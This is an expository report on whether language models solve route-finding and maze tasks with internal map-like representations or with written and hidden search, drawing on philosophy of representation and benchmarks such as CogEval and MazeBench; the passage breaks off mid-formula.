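# Internal maps and step-by-step search in language models: what correct navigation answers show

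## What a correct route can rest on

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a road-by-road description of a town, it can often produce a correct route between two places. Models also answer such questions about real cities that appeared in their training text. Researchers disagree about how much a correct answer reveals. The model may hold something like a map, an internal record of the place. It may instead have worked out that one route by trial, or repeated a route from its training. The difference matters in practice because a map should help the model answer other questions about the place, while a memorised route mostly won't. Psychologists had a related argument about rats in the 1940s, and philosophers of cognitive science still dispute what would settle it.

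### One town, four ways to the same answer

An invented town has eight places, A to H, and eight two-way roads: A-B, A-C, B-D, C-E, D-F, E-G, F-G and G-H. Seven of the places form a ring, and H connects to the ring at G. A traveller from A to H can go round either side. The route through B takes five roads (A-B-D-F-G-H) and the route through C takes four, so the shortest route is A-C-E-G-H.

The easiest way for a model to produce that answer is to have it stored already. If the journey came up often enough in training, the model can reproduce the sequence of moves, or follow a learned rule such as "at C, heading for H, go to E". Either is a stored route, which gives the next move without any wider layout behind it. People can also navigate with this sort of knowledge. Nautilus' *There's No Homunculus In Our Brain Who Guides Us* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Harry Heft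 filmed a drive of just under a mile with nine turns. He cut the footage into one film of the open views and another of the transitions between them, the turns and hill crests where the view ahead disappears. Viewers then had to find their own way along the route. Those who had seen only the transitions did best, better even than people who had watched the whole drive. They may also have formed some picture of the layout, but they found their way by knowing what came next.

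A second way is to search. The model starts from the listed roads and lists the neighbours of one place, then the neighbours of those, until it finds H. Listing one place's neighbours is called expanding it. If the model expands places in the order it finds them (breadth-first search), A yields B and C, B yields D, C yields E, D yields F, E yields G, F yields nothing new, and G yields H, which makes seven expansions. Tracing back from H through G, E and C to A then gives the route. This is in-context search when the roads come from the prompt and the model starts exploring afresh for each question. A model can do it in the text it writes before its answer (written search) or inside the network, without written steps (hidden search).

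Third, the network may hold an internal copy of the eight roads that it can use to answer any question about the town. The copy alone does not contain the route, because no single road joins A to H, so the network still has to combine several roads to find it.

The last possibility is that the network already holds the number of roads on the shortest route between every pair of places. For destination H, the entries are 0 for H, 1 for G, 2 for E and F, 3 for C and D, and 4 for A and B. Finding the way then takes almost no computation. From A, the network compares the neighbours B and C, steps to C because 3 is less than 4, and keeps stepping to the place with the smaller number. A layout that gives each place a position can also guide each step, but less reliably, because a road that starts towards the goal may not lead there.

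In this report, a map-like representation is an internal state that encodes how places are connected or laid out, is not specific to one question, and helps to answer many. The internal copy and the worked-out table both qualify if the model uses them.

### Search needs something to search over

These four bases overlap. Every search needs some record of which places are connected. When the prompt lists the roads, that list can serve as the map, and the model doesn't need an internal one. A model with an internal copy of the roads must still search, or do something similar, to find a route. A model with a distance table needs hardly any search, but only because an earlier computation already combined the roads into distances.

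A single stored next-move rule is a habit, but with enough rules it becomes hard to deny that together they are a map. Eight places give 56 ordered pairs of a current place and a destination, so 56 rules would answer every question about the town. Those rules would also contain the complete road list, because the best next move from X towards Y is Y itself exactly when a road joins the two. Cases along this range differ in how much of the joining of roads into routes happens before a question arrives, and in how many questions it serves.

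In *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea* (2021), the philosopher Elisabeth Camp sketched three mechanisms that could let a rat navigate using place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when the animal is at a particular spot. The first mechanism scans a list of recorded pairs (A to C, C to E and so on), chains pairs that share a member, and labels each chain with its length. The second replays journeys the rat has made, cuts them where a path was blocked, joins the pieces at common endpoints, and picks the combined route that takes the least time to replay. In the third, activity spreads from the starting cell to its neighbours, and on to theirs, until the goal cell becomes active. The system then switches off every cell with fewer than two active neighbours, and the rat heads for whichever neighbour of the starting cell is still active.

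Applied literally, that last pruning rule would work badly in the eight-place town. Every place on the ring has two active neighbours, so B and C would both survive and the choice between them would be random. An easy fix is to trace the spread of activity back from H, which would keep only C. This doesn't affect Camp's larger point that the three mechanisms in one sense compute the same thing but go wrong in different ways. The first two can miss a possible route or miscopy a link while compiling one. The third is less prone to those errors, but it leaves no stable record of separate routes for later use. We can't tell the mechanisms apart from matching correct answers, but we might be able to from their mistakes.

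### Blocking a road

If the road between E and G closes, the shortest route from A to H becomes A-B-D-F-G-H. A model with only the stored route still answers A-C-E-G-H, which is now wrong. A fresh search over the remaining roads finds the new route in seven expansions, the same number as before, but reaches G from F instead of E. A model with an internal copy of the roads also finds it, as long as the model excludes E-G when combining roads into a route.

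The ready-made table is the awkward case.

| Place | Roads to H | Roads to H with E-G closed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 7 |
| F | 2 | 2 |
| G | 1 | 1 |
| H | 0 | 0 |

When the road from C to E closes, three of the map's eight entries go out of date. A traveller who still relies on them goes from A to C, finds the road to E closed, and keeps trying it indefinitely because the listed distances haven't changed. A closure does the most harm to maps with the most distances worked out in advance. A map therefore passes the detour test only if it keeps the individual roads available or if something recalculates the distances.

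Detour tests come from work with animals. In the 1940s the psychologist Edward Tolman trained rats to run a maze to food, then blocked the familiar path and offered them a fan of new ones. Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013) explains that rats with only rewarded habits should have taken the path most like the old one, while rats with something like a map should have preferred a path that pointed towards the food. The rats preferred a path that pointed towards the food. Tolman was testing whether they relied on habit, not whether they could search afresh through a complete list of open paths, which they did not have. Because they had never run the new paths, remembered connections alone would not have been enough, and they needed some sense of where the food was.

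A text prompt that names every open road removes that last demand. CogEval, a set of planning tests for language models, includes detour tasks in Tolman's tradition. Passing one shows that a model was not just reciting an old route, but not that it holds a map, because a model can also pass by searching again. Failure is better evidence of a stored route than success is of a map, but a model can also fail because it relies on an out-of-date table or makes a mistake partway through a search.

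### Inside the network

Where a map or a search could be in a language model depends on how the model runs. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, it passes the text through a stack of layers, and one complete run through the stack is called a forward pass. At every layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for each token position, called the internal state at that position, and the next layer computes new states from these. Attention is the mechanism that lets the state at one position draw on the states at others. In most text-generating models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

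The model then adds the new token to the text and runs another forward pass. The text it writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought, or scratchpad. Each token in it gives the model one more pass and a place to store results for later passes to use.

The restriction to earlier text has a consequence for maps. Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the state at position $i$ after layer $l$. Then

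$$h_i^{(l)} = F_l\left(h_1^{(l-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(l-1)}\right),$$

where $F_l$ is whatever layer $l$ computes. At the bottom of the stack, $h_i^{(0)}$ depends only on token $i$ and its position. Working upwards one layer at a time, the state at position $i$ depends on tokens 1 to $i$ and on nothing later. Suppose the prompt gives the eight roads first and the question second. The states at the road list are then the same whether the question is how to get from A to H or from D to C. They are fixed before the model reads the question, and all questions share them. Software for running these models exploits this by computing the states once and keeping them.

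When the road list comes before the question, whatever the network encodes at the list is independent of the question. One part of the definition of a map-like representation is therefore met automatically, and confirming it by experiment would not be a discovery. It remains open whether those states contain eight separate roads or a town in which every place already has a position relative to the rest. Any search for a route to H has to happen later, at the tokens of the question, in the chain of thought or at the answer, because the model does not yet have H as its goal when it processes the list. None of this is guaranteed if the question comes first, since the states at the list can then vary with it. For a city learned in training, as in a much-debated model trained on Manhattan taxi journeys, the shared store is the network's weights, the learned numbers that stay the same from one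 question to the next.

The position of the closure notice matters for the same reason. If "the road E-G is closed" comes after the list, the model's states at the list were computed for the open town and cannot be changed, so a distance table stored there stays wrong for A, C and E. A model that bases its detour on the notice must do some of the work after reading it, either by searching or by correcting what it takes from the older states. If the experimenter instead deletes E-G from the list and starts a new prompt, the model gets a different town and uses nothing it computed for the old one. A correct detour is weak evidence for a finished internal map in both designs, and in the first it is evidence of fresh computation.

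Researchers have two main tools for examining the states themselves. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read some quantity from the states, such as the number of roads from each place to H. In an intervention, the researcher edits the states and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. For example, a researcher could edit the states at the road list so that they no longer encode E-G, without changing the prompt, and see whether the model now sends its traveller through B.

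### When an internal pattern counts as a map

Suppose a probe recovers the whole town from a model's states. Is that a map? The philosopher Nicholas Shea has given an account that separates two requirements. The first is structural correspondence, which means that relations among the internal items mirror relations among the places. If $f$ assigns a place to each internal item $v$, then some relation $V$ must hold between two items exactly when a road joins their places:

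$$V(v_i, v_j) \Leftrightarrow \mathrm{Road}(f(v_i), f(v_j)).$$

This requirement is far too easy to satisfy. Someone could name eight teaspoons A to H and call two of them related whenever a road in the town joins the places with the same names. The correspondence would be perfect, but the spoons would not be a map. As Shea argued in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), accounts of representation that rest on mirrored structure have failed largely because they don't limit which structure counts, and so they count too many things as representations. Even where a clear correspondence exists, the system may not rely on it. His remedy is the second requirement, that the correspondence "must be used, hence usable". Later processing has to respond to the relation between the items, and the route has to come out right because that relation matches the roads.

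In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a 2021 reply to reviewers of his book of the same name, Shea clarified how strict his standard is. He conceded to Camp that her first mechanism, the list of recorded pairs, is not a structural representation, because each entry is like a little sentence, "this place leads to that one." The mechanism that splices replayed journeys does qualify, because it treats every link between two cells as a measure of how close two places are. But Shea reserved the term "cognitive map" for the third mechanism, where the spreading activity takes in much of the environment at once. A network that merely held the eight roads as eight separate facts would therefore have a map-like representation in the loose sense, provided it used them, but would not meet Shea's standard.

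Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin think that talk of internal maps usually explains nothing. The title of their 2025 paper, *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske's remark that a recipe for cake cannot list a cake, even a small one, among its ingredients. If a map in the head guides the animal, something must read it, and reading a map is the kind of intelligent behavior the theory was meant to explain. Nautilus quotes the neuroscientist Richard Morris raising the same worry in 2007, in terms of a homunculus, a hidden little person who looks at the map.

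Their other objection is that correlation is weak evidence of representation. The temperature and moisture of a brick in an outside wall correlate with the weather, yet hardly anyone would say that the brick represents the weather. On their view, a correlation between brain recordings and the layout of a maze doesn't show that the brain represents the maze either. The researcher chose the layout and looked for it in the recordings, so the researcher may be the only one reading them as a map. Guest and Martin extend the warning to artificial intelligence, where a probe is open to the same objection because a person chose the quantity and trained the probe on the right answers. They also reject the inference that a theory is correct because its output is correct. Someone who buys a cake has learned nothing about baking, and a model can similarly recite a stored route without having learned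 how to find one.

The best reply to the regress is to specify exactly what the reader does, and to make it simple enough to need no understanding. In the eight-place town, the reader of the distance table compares the numbers at neighbouring places and moves to the place with the smallest. This takes no understanding of maps, so the regress stops. Camp's three mechanisms pass the same test, since scanning a list or spreading activity takes no little person inside the system. Shea wrote before Guest and Martin, but his view answers them in substance. He holds that representation requires calculating over internal states in the service of a task, and that being able to decode something from a state is a much weaker condition. The brick's dampness doesn't count as a representation because nothing calculates with it.

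This narrows the disagreement considerably. Guest and Martin would let theorists keep map-like representations, but ask them to specify formally which internal state causes the behaviour and what computation runs on it. Shea's use requirement is in line with this. But the reply works only once someone has identified the reader, and that work is unfinished for rats. John Krakauer, another of Shea's reviewers, objected that there is little evidence that the replayed sequences in the hippocampus cause the animal's choices. Shea pointed to newer evidence from humans but agreed that it was not yet conclusive. He also allowed that the behaviour might depend on a "successor representation", a learned record of which places tend to follow which, instead of a cognitive map.

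Experimenters can rerun a language model on the same prompt with one internal state changed and everything else held fixed, which they can't do with Krakauer's rats. The objection about the brick, which a probe alone does not answer, loses most of its force if removing E-G from the states at the road list sends the traveller through B on the way to H and also reroutes journeys from C to G and from E to F.

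## Written search and token budgets

A written search is the easiest of these mechanisms to observe, because the model leaves it on the page and anyone can count the tokens. For the journey from A to H in the eight-place town, a model using breadth-first search might write this before its answer:

```
Expand A: roads to B, C.     New: B (from A), C (from A).  Waiting: B, C
Expand B: roads to A, D.     New: D (from B).              Waiting: C, D
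Expand C: roads to A, E.     New: E (from C).              Waiting: D, E
Expand D: roads to B, F.     New: F (from D).              Waiting: E, F
Expand E: roads to C, G.     New: G (from E).              Waiting: F, G
Expand F: roads to D, G.     New: none.                    Waiting: G
Expand G: roads to E, F, H.  New: H (from G).              Found H
Back from H: G, E, C, A.     Route: A-C-E-G-H
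```

Each line works as memory for the lines after it. To write the fourth line, the model has to find the next place to expand (D, first in the waiting list on the previous line), look up D's roads in the prompt, and check whether the places they lead to have already turned up (B has, in the first line). These are all lookups in existing text, which attention handles well, so no single forward pass has to do much computation. The model uses the note "G (from E)" only in the last line, to trace the route back. Without the note, it would have to work out again how it reached G.

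*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), which studies how long a chain of thought has to be, describes a search built from these lookups. An idealised model attends to a road, to any earlier mark showing that the place at its far end has been visited, and to that place's entry in the latest list of active places. In each round, the model visits one new place and rewrites the entries for all $n$ places, so it finishes within $n$ rounds and uses on the order of $n^2$ tokens.

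Rewriting the whole list each time uses more tokens than necessary. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) describes a breadth-first scratchpad whose length grows only as $|E|\log|V|$, where $|E|$ is the number of roads and $|V|$ the number of places. The logarithm is there because place names get longer as the number of places grows. Transformers that learned to write this scratchpad were tested on random graphs of 5 to 35 places with one-way roads and no loops, and at every size they judged perfectly whether one place could be reached from another. The paper also proves that some graphs require written steps, and that the number of steps must grow with the graph, by turning the question of whether a string contains an odd number of 1s into a question about reaching one place from another. The proof applies to the worst graphs and to an idealised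 transformer in which each attention lookup picks out a single position, so a real model could still answer easy questions about a small town without writing anything.

### Same route, more dead ends

Suppose a model writes $e$ tokens for each expansion and $m$ tokens for each move in its final route, plus a fixed overhead $c$. If it expands $N$ places to find a route of $L$ roads, a written search costs about

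$$T_{\text{search}} = c + eN + mL.$$

A model that already knows the way, from a stored route or a finished distance table, only has to write the route:

$$T_{\text{known}} = c + mL.$$

The token-budget control tests for the extra term, $eN$. Asking for longer and longer routes doesn't isolate this term, because longer routes take more tokens under both formulas. The problem is especially bad in the eight-place town. Starting from A, breadth-first search finds C after one expansion, E after three, G after five and H after seven, and these places are one, two, three and four roads away. So $N = 2L - 1$ exactly, and tokens plotted against route length give a straight line whether or not the model searches.

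*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) found that token counts rose roughly linearly with solution length even in a puzzle with almost nothing to search, so such a rise alone doesn't show that a model is searching. The player started at one end of a corridor one square wide and had to push a box to a goal at the other end. Three reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, had to list the moves. In correct answers, each extra square of corridor added about 30 tokens for GPT-5-mini, 39 for GPT-oss 120B and 51 for DeepSeek R1, though corridor length explained only 35% to 62% of the variation in token counts. Accuracy fell once a solution needed more than about 25 moves, and Monti and colleagues attributed most of the errors to miscounting the squares.

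A better design keeps the route the same length and adds dead ends. Take a branching maze in which every place opens onto $k$ new ones and the goal is four steps from the start. Exploring every place up to three steps out takes

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3$$

expansions, which comes to 15 with two branches per place and 40 with three. Those are the worst cases. A search that stops when it sees the goal needs between 8 and 15 expansions with two branches and between 14 and 40 with three, so the experimenter should move the goal around and compare averages (11.5 and 27). The answer is four moves long in both mazes. A model that knows the way should write equally little in both, and one that searches in writing should write more than twice as much search in the three-branch maze.

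Under a token cap, this difference affects accuracy. If each expansion takes 25 tokens and the final answer takes another 25, a cap of 600 leaves room for 23 expansions, which is enough for any search of the two-branch maze. In the three-branch maze, 27 places lie three steps out and any of them could lead to the goal, but the search reaches only 10 of them before the cap. Accuracy should therefore drop to about 37% for a model that has to search, while the cap doesn't affect a model that can give the route without a written search.

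| How the model finds the route | Written tokens as dead ends increase | Accuracy with ample room | Accuracy under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written search over the prompt's roads | Rise with the number of expansions | High in both mazes | Falls in the three-branch maze |
| Internal copy of the roads, joined up in writing | Rise with the number of expansions | High in both mazes | Falls in the three-branch maze |
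| Finished internal distances | Flat | High in both mazes | Unchanged |
| Stored route | Flat | High only for mazes met in training | Unchanged |
| Hidden search | Flat | Probably lower in the three-branch maze | Unchanged |

The control is therefore better at detecting written search than at detecting internal maps. A rising token count is good evidence that the model is searching in its written output, though it may be searching an internal copy of the roads rather than the list in the prompt. A flat count is consistent with three quite different explanations. Prompt length can also affect the results. The three-branch maze has 120 roads and the two-branch maze has 30, so a model may do worse on the larger maze only because it misreads a longer prompt. Adding 90 roads to the smaller maze, in a region not connected to the start, gives both prompts the same number of roads without requiring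 more search.

### CogEval and the models of 2023

Early tests of maps in language models mostly assessed the answers, not the computation used to produce them. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig et al., 2023) tested eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1 and LLaMA-13B. Its prompts were text versions of human planning experiments that had used videos or images. They drew on six graphs. Three were simple graphs built from lines and trees, and three were "community" graphs, in which places form dense clusters with few links between them. The places could be rooms, people or objects. In one prompt, a lobby leads through rooms 1, 3 and 5 to a chest with $10 and through rooms 2, 4 and 6 to a chest with $50, and the model has to choose the first room.

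GPT-4 averaged 0.99 out of 1 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. The community graphs were much harder. The models could list the individual links correctly, but when they had to combine them into a route, they invented links, took unnecessarily long routes or went in circles. When the goal was one cluster away, GPT-4 found the shortest path in none of 30 runs at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and in at most 10% of runs at higher temperatures. Graph size alone doesn't explain the difficulty, since models often did worse on a graph of 15 places in three clusters than on one of 16 places in four better-connected clusters.

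Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models showed no ready-made ability to plan or to understand cognitive maps, and that their successes probably came from memorised routes. This is plausible for the small graphs, because the prompt describes every path from beginning to end and the model only has to copy a path or change one step of it. The prompts for community graphs listed single links, which the model had to join into paths.

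A second experiment added a paragraph to GPT-4's prompt explaining either breadth-first search or depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up. Both helped GPT-4 find shortest paths within a cluster. For a goal one cluster away, only the breadth-first paragraph helped, and only slightly, at temperature 0.5. The paragraph explained that breadth-first search keeps a queue of places to visit but did not tell GPT-4 to write the queue down, so a wrong answer could mean that GPT-4 had searched badly or that it had not really searched. The results are from 2023 and are weak evidence about later models that write thousands of tokens of working before they answer.

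### Drawing the grid before planning

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, trained a model to write out its search in full. The model had to find the only valid path from start to goal in a grid with obstacles, described in text. It was trained on 50,000 grids of up to 10 by 10 squares and tested on 3,000 grids of up to 20 by 20. For each square it explored, the model wrote the possible moves and the square each led to. It continued until it had connected start and goal, then traced the path through the written search. Kim and colleagues call the resulting tree a cognitive map.

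They compared the model that wrote the tree with one trained to give the moves directly and one trained on an ordinary chain of thought, which wrote the squares of the correct path but none of the alternatives. The model that wrote the tree produced the optimal plan in 76.5% of test grids, against 26.5% for the ordinary chain of thought and 19.0% for no written steps. It also generalized fairly well to longer prompts, solving more than 20% at about 1,200 tokens, twice the training maximum.

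The scratchpad in this experiment holds a map, in that it records squares and the connections between them. But the model writes a new map for each question, so the scratchpad is a written search that produces a map. (A tree grown from the goal could also be used for other starting points, so the model could write it once for several questions.) One weakness of the comparison is that a tree is longer than a single path, so the successful model had more tokens as well as more useful ones. Giving the other two models the same number of tokens, filled with something else, would have separated these advantages.

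Prompting could not replace the training. Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 all failed to produce useful trees when given up to four worked examples, though o1 reached up to 38% when the examples showed only problems and solutions. Within two years, models were writing out mazes as text grids without any examples. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) built MazeBench, a set of 110 maze images, and found that models typically converted each image into a text grid and then tried out paths. When a prompt forbade text grids and step-by-step search, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still began listing the walls row by row. GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes with that prompt and 19 of 20 with the standard one.

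MazeBench also varied the amount of reasoning, using OpenAI's reasoning effort setting. GPT-5.5 solved 15 of the 100 core mazes with no reasoning, 92 at low effort and 96 at medium, while its total output rose from about 10,000 tokens to 101,000 and then 209,000. With no reasoning, it solved all eight of the nearly empty grids, where the path is a straight line, but only 7 of the other 92. This is roughly the result to expect from the token-budget control if the model searches in writing. It isn't the decisive version of that control, because the start, goal and route length vary from maze to maze. One group of mazes keeps the grid at 9 by 9 and varies the density of walls, and it would need only equal route lengths to become the decisive version.

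When Rodríguez Salgado gave Claude Opus 4.7 the correct grid as text instead of an image, its score rose from 31 to 90 out of 100, and its tokens per solved maze fell from 13,189 to 2,285. Most of its difficulty had been in reading the image. A high token count on an image can therefore come from searching a grid that the model copied wrongly, so a test of search should supply the connections as text.

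### Cheaper searches

The prediction of 15 and 40 expansions assumes that the model searches forwards without information about the goal's direction. In the eight-place town, a search that starts from H finds A after five expansions (H, G, E, F and C) instead of seven.

Searching backwards from the goal saves much more in the branching maze, because the dead ends fan out from the start and the search avoids most of them. If the maze stops at the fourth step and all roads are two-way, a backward search takes at most 6 expansions with two branches per place and at most 8 with three. An experimenter who expected 15 and 40 would see an almost flat token count and might conclude that the model has a map. Kim and colleagues have shown that models can learn to search backwards and even do better that way. Their 76.5% came from trees grown backwards from the goal, while the same method run forwards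 reached 61.8%. A fair maze therefore needs as many dead ends around the goal as around the start.

Guided search saves work in another way. The standard algorithm, A\*, expands the place with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the distance already travelled to place $n$ and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance still to go. On a grid, the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal give a good estimate, and a search that uses it can ignore many squares on the wrong side. A bare list of roads between places with arbitrary names offers no such estimate. This makes the list the better test material, and it also makes a partial saving interesting. If a model searches a bare road list in writing with fewer expansions than a blind search would need from either end, it must be getting its sense of direction from somewhere, and a rough internal layout is one candidate.

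Models can also write more tokens than they need. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment on layered graphs whose edges have different weights. Some models trained on efficient search records, which store the lowest-weight path to each place so that it is never computed twice. Others trained on inefficient records with a lot of backtracking, and these models predicted their next token more confidently. The useful comparison is therefore between one model's token counts on mazes with equally long routes, because a large count alone doesn't show how much search a maze requires.

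### When the written steps are not the search

The control assumes that the written steps are the ones that find the route. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested that assumption by training transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each on a 30-by-30 grid. Every training example contained a maze, the log of an A\* search through it and the resulting path. The log had a strict format, so a program could check every line the model wrote for errors such as exploring a wall or expanding a square that was not on the waiting list. On new mazes of the same type, the model found a valid path 79.9% of the time, and in 97.7% of those cases its log was valid too.

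A model can find correct paths without writing a valid search log. The researchers shuffled the logs so that each training maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. A model trained on these mismatched pairs wrote tidy logs unrelated to the maze it was given, and the checker rejected every log that came with a correct path. The model still found a valid path 83.3% of the time, compared with 10.0% for a model trained on mazes and paths without logs. After further training that rewarded correct paths, the model with mismatched logs reached 99.5%, compared with 89.6% for the model with proper logs.

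These logs clearly help the networks without searching the maze. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the logs help because their format is consistent, not because their content is correct. The extra tokens may also give the network more forward passes, in which it computes something that it doesn't write down. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The networks were small and specialised, though a similar experiment on Qwen3 8B, a pretrained language model, gave largely consistent results. For the token-budget control, a long and orderly search record is therefore not enough to show that the model used it.

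The length of a log can also mislead. On familiar mazes, the log length of the model with proper logs closely tracked the length of a real A\* search, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 means exactly the same order). On mazes from a different generator, the correlation was 0.02. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) gave a model of the same design 100 grids with no walls. The model solved five, and on some of the easiest it wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. The two teams share members, and both conclude that length reflects how familiar a maze is, not how difficult.

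That conclusion is slightly too strong for routes that a model gets right. The model whose correlation dropped to 0.02 solved none of the mazes from that other generator, so the figure describes only failed attempts. The control should count tokens only for correct answers, because failures are not a sound measure of search effort. On mazes the model could mostly solve, the token count was a good guide to that effort.

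A more direct test is to change "G (from E)" to "G (from F)" in the trace from A to H and let the model continue. A model that relies on the trace would follow it back through F, D and B and answer A-B-D-F-G-H, which is one road too long. If the model still answers A-C-E-G-H, it either found the route some other way or corrected the error, and the text after the edit may show which.

Researchers can't examine a model's written search when the provider withholds the text. Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning is hidden by default, but Google's interface reports how many tokens it used, and Rodríguez Salgado found a median of 7,861 per maze. Token counts are enough to compare mazes with few and many dead ends, but they don't show whether the model searched, looped or drew the grid wrongly. MazeBench's readable examples of search come from Claude models. Token counts can also mislead when used to compare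 providers. Gemini 3 Flash used 14 times as many tokens per solved maze as GPT-5.5 at low effort, but that figure divides all tokens, including those used on failed mazes, by the number of solved mazes. Per maze attempted, the ratio is about eight.

Some models reason without writing tokens. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) studies a model that feeds its internal state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. The paper shows, in theory and in experiments, that such a model can efficiently work out which places in a graph are reachable. The model's effort would have to be measured in computation steps, because its visible text could be equally short for every maze.

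### When a cap cuts off the answer

A model with a token limit may fail because it runs out of tokens, even if its method is correct. This possibility was central to a dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. The models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near that size they began to write less, usually with most of their allowance unused. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

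Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote. At about ten tokens a move, listing the moves takes some 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, which exceeds the token limit. Models also cut their lists short on purpose. One wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked several models for a short computer program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens.

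The reply's most damaging point was that some test cases of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that a boat for $k$ people can carry $N$ pairs across only if $k \geq 4$ or $N \leq 2k - 1$. A boat for three can therefore carry at most five pairs across, but the original test included cases with six or more.

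Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases in a revised version, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks, but the collapse remained. With eight disks, the full solution has 255 moves and takes about 2,550 tokens, 4% of the allowance, yet the first illegal move typically came at around move 40. Neither a token limit nor a decision to stop early can explain that error, because stopping early would leave a correct but unfinished list. Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before they reached the limit. On the smaller puzzles, the evidence favors Shojaee and colleagues' view that a lack of tokens didn't cause the collapse.

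The models could have failed even if they were able to reason, because a long list of moves gives small errors many chances to occur. At 99.99% accuracy per token, the chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake is about 37%. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this explanation by keeping the puzzle at ten disks and asking for only the first $c$ moves, with the disks' labels shuffled so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. As $c$ increased, accuracy fell along the curve that accumulating random errors would produce. Such errors can occur even at temperature 0, which removes only the randomness in choosing a token, because the network can still compute a wrong token as the likeliest. This explanation is therefore compatible with Shojaee and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek R1 still collapsed at temperature 0, though they took that finding as evidence against the idea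 that long outputs fail through chance.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) used nine puzzles, including Hanoi, to test two models with larger token budgets. GPT-5 Pro can handle 400,000 tokens of prompt and output, and Gemini 3 Pro can handle 1,048,576. The paper also describes a sharp collapse on Hanoi as errors compound over longer solutions.

The Tower of Hanoi has the same drawback as the corridor for studying internal maps, because a well-known algorithm gives every move and most of the necessary writing is the answer itself. In the branching maze, the answer is only four moves long, which leaves nearly all of a capped token budget for search. In both settings, interpreting a drop in token count requires checking whether the route is correct, since a model that writes less has probably stopped searching too early if the route is wrong,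 but may be using an internal map if it is right.

The problems in the Hanoi dispute also affect maze tests. Rodríguez Salgado gave GPT-5.5 ten mazes of 20 by 20 squares with a limit of 8,192 output tokens. The model solved four. Rodríguez Salgado attributes the six failures to the limit, but only two reached it. In a third, the model wrongly said the goal was unreachable. In the other three, it gave the correct length for the shortest route but a path that did not match the answer key. Those paths may have been wrong, or the key may have been incomplete, since it lists at most 50 shortest paths per maze. Checking each path move by move against the walls would show whether it was valid.

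## Direct answers: removing the written steps

The direct-answer condition removes the text between the question and the answer to test whether a model relies on it. A model that finds routes by writing out a search should do much worse without that text, while one that already holds the distances should do about as well as before.

### How to stop a model from writing

The simplest method is to tell the model to give only the answer, but models don't always follow the instruction. In MazeBench, Rodríguez Salgado told every model to reply with only a filled-in form giving the grid size, the length of the shortest path and the moves. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 used about 100 tokens per maze, roughly what the form requires, while Claude Opus 4.6 used about 910 because it copied out the grid and tried paths in its reply. Anyone who scored only the final answers would have mistaken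 this for a direct-answer condition.

Experimenters can also switch off reasoning in the provider's settings. This removes the hidden chain of thought, but not necessarily the visible one, as the Opus 4.6 replies show. The option is no longer available for the strongest models. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 among the models whose thinking users cannot turn off. OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol that set reasoning effort to "none". A researcher could keep only the replies in which a model skipped reasoning, but that sample would be biased toward easy questions, because models tend to skip reasoning on those.

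The strictest version allows a single token. If the places have one-letter names, "C" can fully answer where to go first on the way from A to H. The researcher can cap the output at one token, or write the beginning of the reply ("The first place is") and let the model continue. A cap works only if reasoning is off, because OpenAI counts hidden reasoning towards the limit and a model can reach it before writing a visible word. According to Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Fable 5.1, a request that includes the beginning of the reply returns an error. Researchers can avoid both restrictions by running models with downloadable weights on their own machines.

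Another option is to ask for the route first and an explanation afterwards. The explanation then comes too late to help the model find the route. If the model keeps to that order, it should be about as accurate as when it gives the route alone.

### Why a whole route is a leaky test

Even an obedient model gets some room to work if the answer is a whole route. Suppose the network has $d$ layers. After reading the question, the model can do at most $d$ layers of computation in sequence before the first token of the answer. Each later pass can build on the tokens already written, so the $j$th token can depend on a sequence of up to

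$$D_j = jd$$

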